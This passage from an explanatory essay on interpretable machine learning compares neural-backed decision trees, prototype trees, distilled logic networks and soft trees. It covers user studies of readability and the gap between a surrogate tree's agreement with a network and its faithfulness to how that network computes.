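Soft trees that work directly on pixels do not classify photographs well. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) kept every layer of a trained image classifier except the last, which they turned into a tree. That layer has one list of weights for each class. They grouped the classes with the most similar lists, pair by pair, until one tree joined them all, and gave each inner node the average of the lists below it. They also trained the network further so that its features would suit the tree's decisions. To classify a photograph, the network computes the features and the tree picks the leaf with the highest path probability.

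On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, this neural-backed decision tree had an accuracy of 76.60% in 2020, only 0.63 points below the original network's 77.23%. A reader can follow a sequence such as animal, mammal, cat, but the layers that turn pixels into features remain as unreadable as before. The names of the nodes are also not part of the calculation. Wan and colleagues took them from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, by finding the most specific noun that covers all the classes below a node. The network may have grouped fish with boats because both appear in water, but WordNet has no noun for things that appear in water.

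In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) tried to make each node visible as well. Their ProtoTree uses a ResNet50 network to turn a photograph into a grid of feature lists, one for each patch. Every inner node stores a prototype, which is a feature list of the same kind, and measures the prototype's distance $d$ to the most similar patch. The photograph goes right with probability $e^{-d}$, so a close match makes the right branch nearly certain. After training, the closest patch from the training photographs replaces each prototype, so the reader can see it. One path identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

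A ProtoTree that classified 200 species of birds used about 200 prototypes, with an average of 8.3 on a path, and was 82.2% accurate. Less interpretable models using images of the same size were 85.8% to 87.5% accurate. Averaging five ProtoTrees raised the accuracy to 87.2%, but a reader then has to check up to 45 prototypes for one bird.

The patches did expose some dubious reasoning. One tree used a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, because the terns in the training photographs were usually surrounded by sky or water. But readers still can't see how ResNet50 computes the similarity between two patches. A reader shown a patch of red feathers can't tell whether the colour, the texture or the outline mattered. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always clear why the model rates an image as similar to a prototype. They also found that prototypes near the root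 were sometimes less meaningful than those near the leaves, probably because a single patch has to divide so many species into two groups. The root of Frosst and Hinton's MNIST tree also has to divide all the digits into two groups.

### Using the teacher only in training

Frosst and Hinton gave the student a fixed, readable form and used the neural network only to make it more accurate. Suh and Jha took the same approach in November 2026 with a different student. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, they trained networks of logic gates on 20 tables of data. Each network turns its inputs into true-or-false statements, such as whether a blood value exceeds a threshold. Gates then combine these statements with operations such as AND and OR, and the network predicts the class with the most true outputs. After training, the logic network has no hidden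 layers of weighted sums.

They tried four ways of distilling and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the separate classes. On 17 of the 20 datasets, the best of the four beat the undistilled logic network. The largest gain was 15.55 points, on a liver disease dataset, while all four did worse than the undistilled network on a stroke dataset. But choosing the best of four results on the test data overstates the method's benefit. The version that tuned the distillation settings together with the network's design did better than the undistilled network in ten cases and worse in eight, with an average gain of only about 0.2 points.

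Even with an accurate teacher, a student model is still limited by its form. On Letter, the best distilled logic network reached 75.46%, compared with 97.00% for its teacher. The logic networks ranged from nine to about 1,900 operations, so some were much easier to read than others.

Suh and Jha trace one patient through a small network for hepatitis C. The network uses four of the 12 available measurements and classifies the patient as diseased by eight votes to seven. The conditions behind the decision include low levels of two liver enzymes, AST and GGT. Doctors normally treat high levels as a sign of liver damage, so the trace gives an expert a specific reason to question the model.

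### What happened when people read trees

All the judgements of readability so far come from the people who built the models. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) asked 15 participants to use three models that balance a pole on a moving cart: a decision tree, a decision list (a tree whose tests form a single chain) and a neural network. For each model, participants worked out what it would do in five situations, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. The researchers also timed them.

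Participants rated the tree and the list higher than the network and finished faster with them. All differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The network was a simplified one, with weights reduced to two values and no nonlinear functions. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The paper does not report how often they predicted the models' actions correctly, so the results measure speed and opinion more than understanding.

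Silva and colleagues trained a soft tree, then converted it into an ordinary one for this study by keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node and making every decision hard. They did this because they regarded weighted sums and gradual transitions as the two obstacles to reading a soft tree. Their study therefore supports ordinary trees with few inputs, but provides little evidence about Frosst and Hinton's eight filters.

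The surveys by Wan and colleagues came closer to testing understanding. Participants saw three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to find the mistake from the explanations without seeing the final prediction. They succeeded in 237 of 600 cases with the neural-backed tree's decisions and in 87 with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's prediction. Random guessing would succeed in about 200 cases, so the tree's explanations helped only a little, partly because they omitted the last decision on each path, where about 37% of the tree's errors occurred. Wan and colleagues instead stress that participants did nearly three times as well with the tree as with saliency maps.

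Another of their surveys suggests that a readable path can make people trust a model too much. Participants classified very blurred images using two conflicting predictions, one from the tree with its path and one from the network with a saliency map. Each model was right on 30% of the images, but participants agreed with the tree 52% of the time and with the network 28%. In a third survey, 65.9% of those who expressed a preference trusted the tree's explanation more. The share was 73.5% for images that both models had misclassified.

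*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure readability without user studies, which are expensive. The method rewrites each model as a plain Python program that spells out every operation. It uses the time the program takes to reach one decision as a proxy for the effort of following that decision, and the program's length as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole model. Ordinary trees scored as more readable than neural networks on running time, which agrees with earlier user studies. But a small network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters on program length, because a tree contains many branches that any one decision skips.

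The user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite also found ordinary trees easier to understand than trees with weighted sums at their nodes, as Frosst and Hinton's tree has. The Python measure cannot show whether pictures of the filters make up for this, because it would count 784 multiplications both for an MNIST filter that showed the missing strokes of an 8 and for one that showed a meaningless grey pattern, a difference only human readers could see.

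## Does the tree explain the network it was trained on?

A tree distilled from a network could explain three things. The path to a leaf can explain the tree's own prediction. If the tree has high fidelity, meaning that its predictions usually match the network's, we can also use it to predict the network's output. The tree might also show how the network computes that output, which would make it faithful to the network's mechanism. Fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, because two programs can produce the same output by different methods.

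Frosst and Hinton claim that the path explains the tree's own prediction, which is exactly true when the tree answers from its most probable leaf. They aim for fidelity by training the tree to mimic the network's mapping from inputs to outputs, but they do not claim faithfulness to how the network computes that mapping. They write that the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network.

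Suppose a bank replaces the network it uses for loan decisions with a soft tree. If the tree rejects an applicant whom the network would have accepted, the path through the tree still correctly explains the rejection, even though the tree may be the worse model. If the bank instead keeps the network and uses the tree as a surrogate to explain the network's decisions, the tree would give reasons for rejecting an applicant whom the network had accepted. Even when the two agree, they may reach the decision in different ways. Criticisms of a tree's fidelity or faithfulness therefore apply to its use as a surrogate, not to its use as a replacement for the network, which is what Frosst and Hinton propose.

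### The argument against surrogates

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a surrogate that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary, and that any other surrogate gives some wrong explanations. A surrogate that agrees with a network in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and someone who sees only the explanation can't tell which cases those are.

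Rudin adds that a surrogate with almost identical predictions may still rely on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin objects that the scores might instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

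Rudin recommends deploying a model that people can inspect, as Frosst and Hinton do. She also doubts that this usually reduces accuracy, but their tree made four times as many errors on MNIST as the network. When the loss is that large, someone may have good reason to keep the network, and an approximate description of it could be better than none. They can run both models on every case and discard the explanation whenever the answers differ. This deals with the 10% of cases that the explanation gets wrong, but not with Rudin's point about features, because two models can agree on a case while relying on different features. The tree can at most suggest a hypothesis about the network. If the tree relies on a certain patch of pixels, for example, one can erase the patch and see whether the network's answer changes.

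### What the accuracies reveal about agreement

Frosst and Hinton report how often the tree and the network are right, but not how often they agree. If they tested both on the same cases, the two accuracies $a$ and $b$ set limits on the fidelity $F$:

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a - b| .$$

On MNIST the network made 79 errors and the distilled tree 324, so the two agree on between 95.97% and 97.55% of the test set. Agreement is lowest if they never misclassify the same image, because they then differ on all 403 images that either gets wrong. It is highest if the tree repeats each of the network's 79 errors with the same wrong digit, because they then differ only on the tree's other 245 errors. For Letter the limits are 76.9% and 85.1%. They cannot be calculated for Connect4 because Frosst and Hinton do not give the network's accuracy.

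Most of the agreement on MNIST comes from both models being right. The tree trained only on true labels must have agreed with the network on between 93.66% and 95.24% of the images. Distillation raised agreement by at least 0.7 points, but any other method that made the tree equally accurate would have done so too. On Letter, the undistilled tree's agreement range, 73.9% to 82.1%, overlaps with the distilled tree's, so distillation may not have raised agreement there.

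Someone auditing the network would care most about its 79 errors, and the limits do not show whether the tree repeats any of them. Even measuring overall agreement might not settle this. At 96.76% agreement, the tree could have repeated as many as 39 of the errors, or it could have misread all 79 images as other wrong digits. An auditor would need the agreement on the network's errors alone, which is easy to calculate with both models and the true labels.

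The training targets on MNIST also favoured accuracy over fidelity to the network, because they combined its predictions with the true labels. For example, if the network gives an image of a 3 a probability of 0.6 of being an "8" and 0.4 of being a "3", an equal mixture with the true label raises the probability of "3" to 0.7. The tree is then trained to give a different answer from the network, which makes it a better replacement but a less faithful surrogate. Such corrections may have been rare, since a network this accurate probably made few errors on its training images.

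In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested how adding true labels to distillation affects students that are neural networks. When the teacher was a single network of the same design as the student, adding true labels made the student more accurate but did not reliably increase its agreement with the teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble, giving the true labels a weight of 10% helped slightly, while most of the other weights they tried reduced both accuracy and agreement.

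### Trees that imitate controllers

Researchers have also distilled networks that control things such as game characters and simulated cars. A network's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a policy for playing a Mario game into soft trees and inspected the filters to see which parts of the input led to which actions. They called this a preliminary step towards interpreting the policy. In the lecture slides *When RL and Control meet* (2025), their co-author Ann Nowé presents the work as a way to find, after training, which features matter. The tree is therefore a surrogate whose filters show what it uses to imitate the network, and someone still has to check whether the network uses the same things.

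Agreement is harder to interpret in control than in classification, because several actions may be equally good. Nowé describes an agent that must reach the top right corner of a 20-by-20 grid while avoiding some mud near the centre. From most cells, going up and going right are equally good, so a student could often differ from its teacher and do just as well. Two rules, going right until the last column and then going up, fail only near the mud, and a refined list of seven rules is optimal. A student that had to copy every arbitrary choice between up and right would need many more rules.

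Dahlin and colleagues measured both agreement with the network and performance. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Their network had 1,419 parameters. Their best soft tree had 190 and scored slightly worse on average, though the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. They concluded that agreeing with the network in about 80% of states was enough for comparable performance. However, they measured agreement over an even grid of 10,000 combinations of position and velocity, some of which the car may rarely reach. Hard trees with 330 to 570 parameters scored as well as the network or slightly better.

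A tree can match a network's performance while reproducing very little of what the network computes. On CartPole, a task that involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, Dahlin and colleagues trained a network with 38,531 parameters that achieved the maximum score in every test, and a hard tree with six parameters did the same. The tree's score shows that the task is easy but reveals almost nothing about the network.

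### Hardening and retraining the tree

Ding and colleagues trained soft trees to imitate hand-written controllers. A soft tree of depth 2 chose the same action as the CartPole controller in 94.1% of cases and scored the full 500. They then hardened the tree as Silva and colleagues had, keeping one feature at each node and making every decision deterministic. Agreement fell to 49.7%, about what choosing randomly between the two possible actions would achieve, and the average score fell to 39.9. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, hardening a tree of depth 7 reduced agreement from 88.9% to 62.7%.

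These losses do not apply to Frosst and Hinton's tree, because taking the answer from the most probable leaf leaves every filter intact. Dropping features can destroy a rule that depends on a combination of them. One simple CartPole solution, for example, pushes right whenever

$$3\theta + \dot\theta > 0 ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the pole and $\dot\theta$ is how fast it is changing. A single test of one feature can't express this sum. The feature selection may also have made the damage worse. As Ding and colleagues print their rule, it keeps the feature with the largest weight, so it would pass over a strongly negative weight even if that feature mattered most.

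Hardening should do less damage if the tree keeps its weights and its decisions are already close to certain. Moayyedi and Yang prepared their bridge-maintenance trees for hardening by dividing each node's score by a temperature that they gradually lowered during training, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$. At a temperature of 0.01, a score of only 0.05 sends an input right with probability 0.99, so hardening changes that decision very little.

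A more serious problem for a surrogate is that retraining can produce a different tree. Ding and colleagues trained the same kind of tree several times on the same data and measured the distance between the resulting weights. On average, two trained trees were 0.21 apart on CartPole and 0.50 apart on LunarLander, while a trained tree and a random one were about 0.9 apart. If two trees imitate the same controller about equally well but differ this much, at least one of them must be a poor guide to how the controller works.

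Ding and colleagues also ran the most direct test of faithfulness in any of these studies. The LunarLander controller was a hand-written program, so they could turn its actual rules into a tree and compare the trained trees with it. The trained trees agreed with about 85% of the controller's actions, but their weights were hardly closer to the controller's tree (a distance of 0.84) than to random trees (0.92).

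Some of the distance may not matter, because reversing the signs of a node's filter and bias and swapping its two branches makes the tree's weights look very different but leaves its predictions exactly the same. The distance measure does not appear to allow for this. However, Ding and colleagues also compared how strongly each input affected the output, which such a swap would not change. Three trees of depth 5, trained in the same way, agreed with the LunarLander controller in 95.9% to 97.9% of cases, but the inputs that mattered most still differed considerably from tree to tree. Ding and colleagues concluded that trees trained to imitate a controller are unsuitable for interpreting it. They did not test this on neural networks, whose policies could be easier or harder to recover.

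Instability matters less when the tree replaces the network, because each tree still explains its own decisions. But it weakens general lessons drawn from a single tree, such as Frosst and Hinton's conclusion, based on one root filter, that there are two types of Connect4 game.

### Students that improve without copying

Distilling into a neural network can also give low fidelity. Stanton and colleagues distilled neural networks into students of the same design, which could in principle have copied their teachers perfectly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, students and teachers still agreed on fewer than 80% of test images after 50,000 synthetic images were added to the training data. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, so they can't have copied them perfectly. The accuracy of these students fell as the synthetic images brought them closer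 to their teacher.

Stanton and colleagues also used a control that studies of distilled trees could adopt. They trained a second student to imitate a different, independently trained teacher, then measured its agreement with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as well as the first teacher's own student did. Much of the agreement therefore came from all the models being fairly accurate, not from anything specific to one teacher.

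They traced the problem mainly to training. Students often failed to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. When they started a student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, it came to match the teacher almost perfectly if the teacher's share was 37.5%, but not if it was 25%. A soft tree can't start from its teacher's weights because its structure is different.

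Extra data can still help on simple tasks. In an MNIST experiment, Stanton and colleagues trained a small teacher network on only 200 images, which made it about 85% accurate, and had it label a much larger collection of handwritten characters. When trained on enough of these examples, a student network of the same design agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it must have copied most of the teacher's errors. This supports Frosst and Hinton's untested suggestion that the network should label additional data, although a tree may lack the capacity to match a network so closely.

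Distilled language models can also perform better without agreeing more with their teachers. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled larger models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smaller students by up to 10% on average. On two of six mathematics benchmarks, however, students that performed better agreed significantly less with their teachers, and on the other four there was no significant relationship between performance and agreement. Better students also did not reliably write out reasoning more like the teacher's.

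Distilled trees can also outperform their teachers. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that hard trees with up to 1,024 leaves matched their teacher networks on most control tasks and did much worse on two complex simulations of walking and running. On LunarLander the tree did much better than the network, perhaps because the network had overfitted and the simpler tree had not. Such a tree may be the better controller, but it can't accurately explain why the network performed badly.

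Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, compared the inputs that a tree and its teacher network relied on. The network controlled a simulated power grid by changing how lines and other equipment were connected inside substations. A hard tree with 100 leaves matched the network's top-ranked action, out of 219, in 78.3% of test states, and picked one of its top three in 99.9%. These figures are hard to judge without a baseline, because a single leaf, which always gave the same action, covered 89.6% of the samples. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulations, compared with 37 for the network.

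Dmitruka and Freivalds tested what each model relied on by shuffling the values of one input at a time and measuring the effect. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree mainly on how the equipment was connected. An engineer who used the tree to learn what the network responds to would therefore probably look at the wrong inputs. But shuffling can mislead when inputs are correlated, and a grid's connections affect the loads on its lines, so the real difference may be smaller than it appears.
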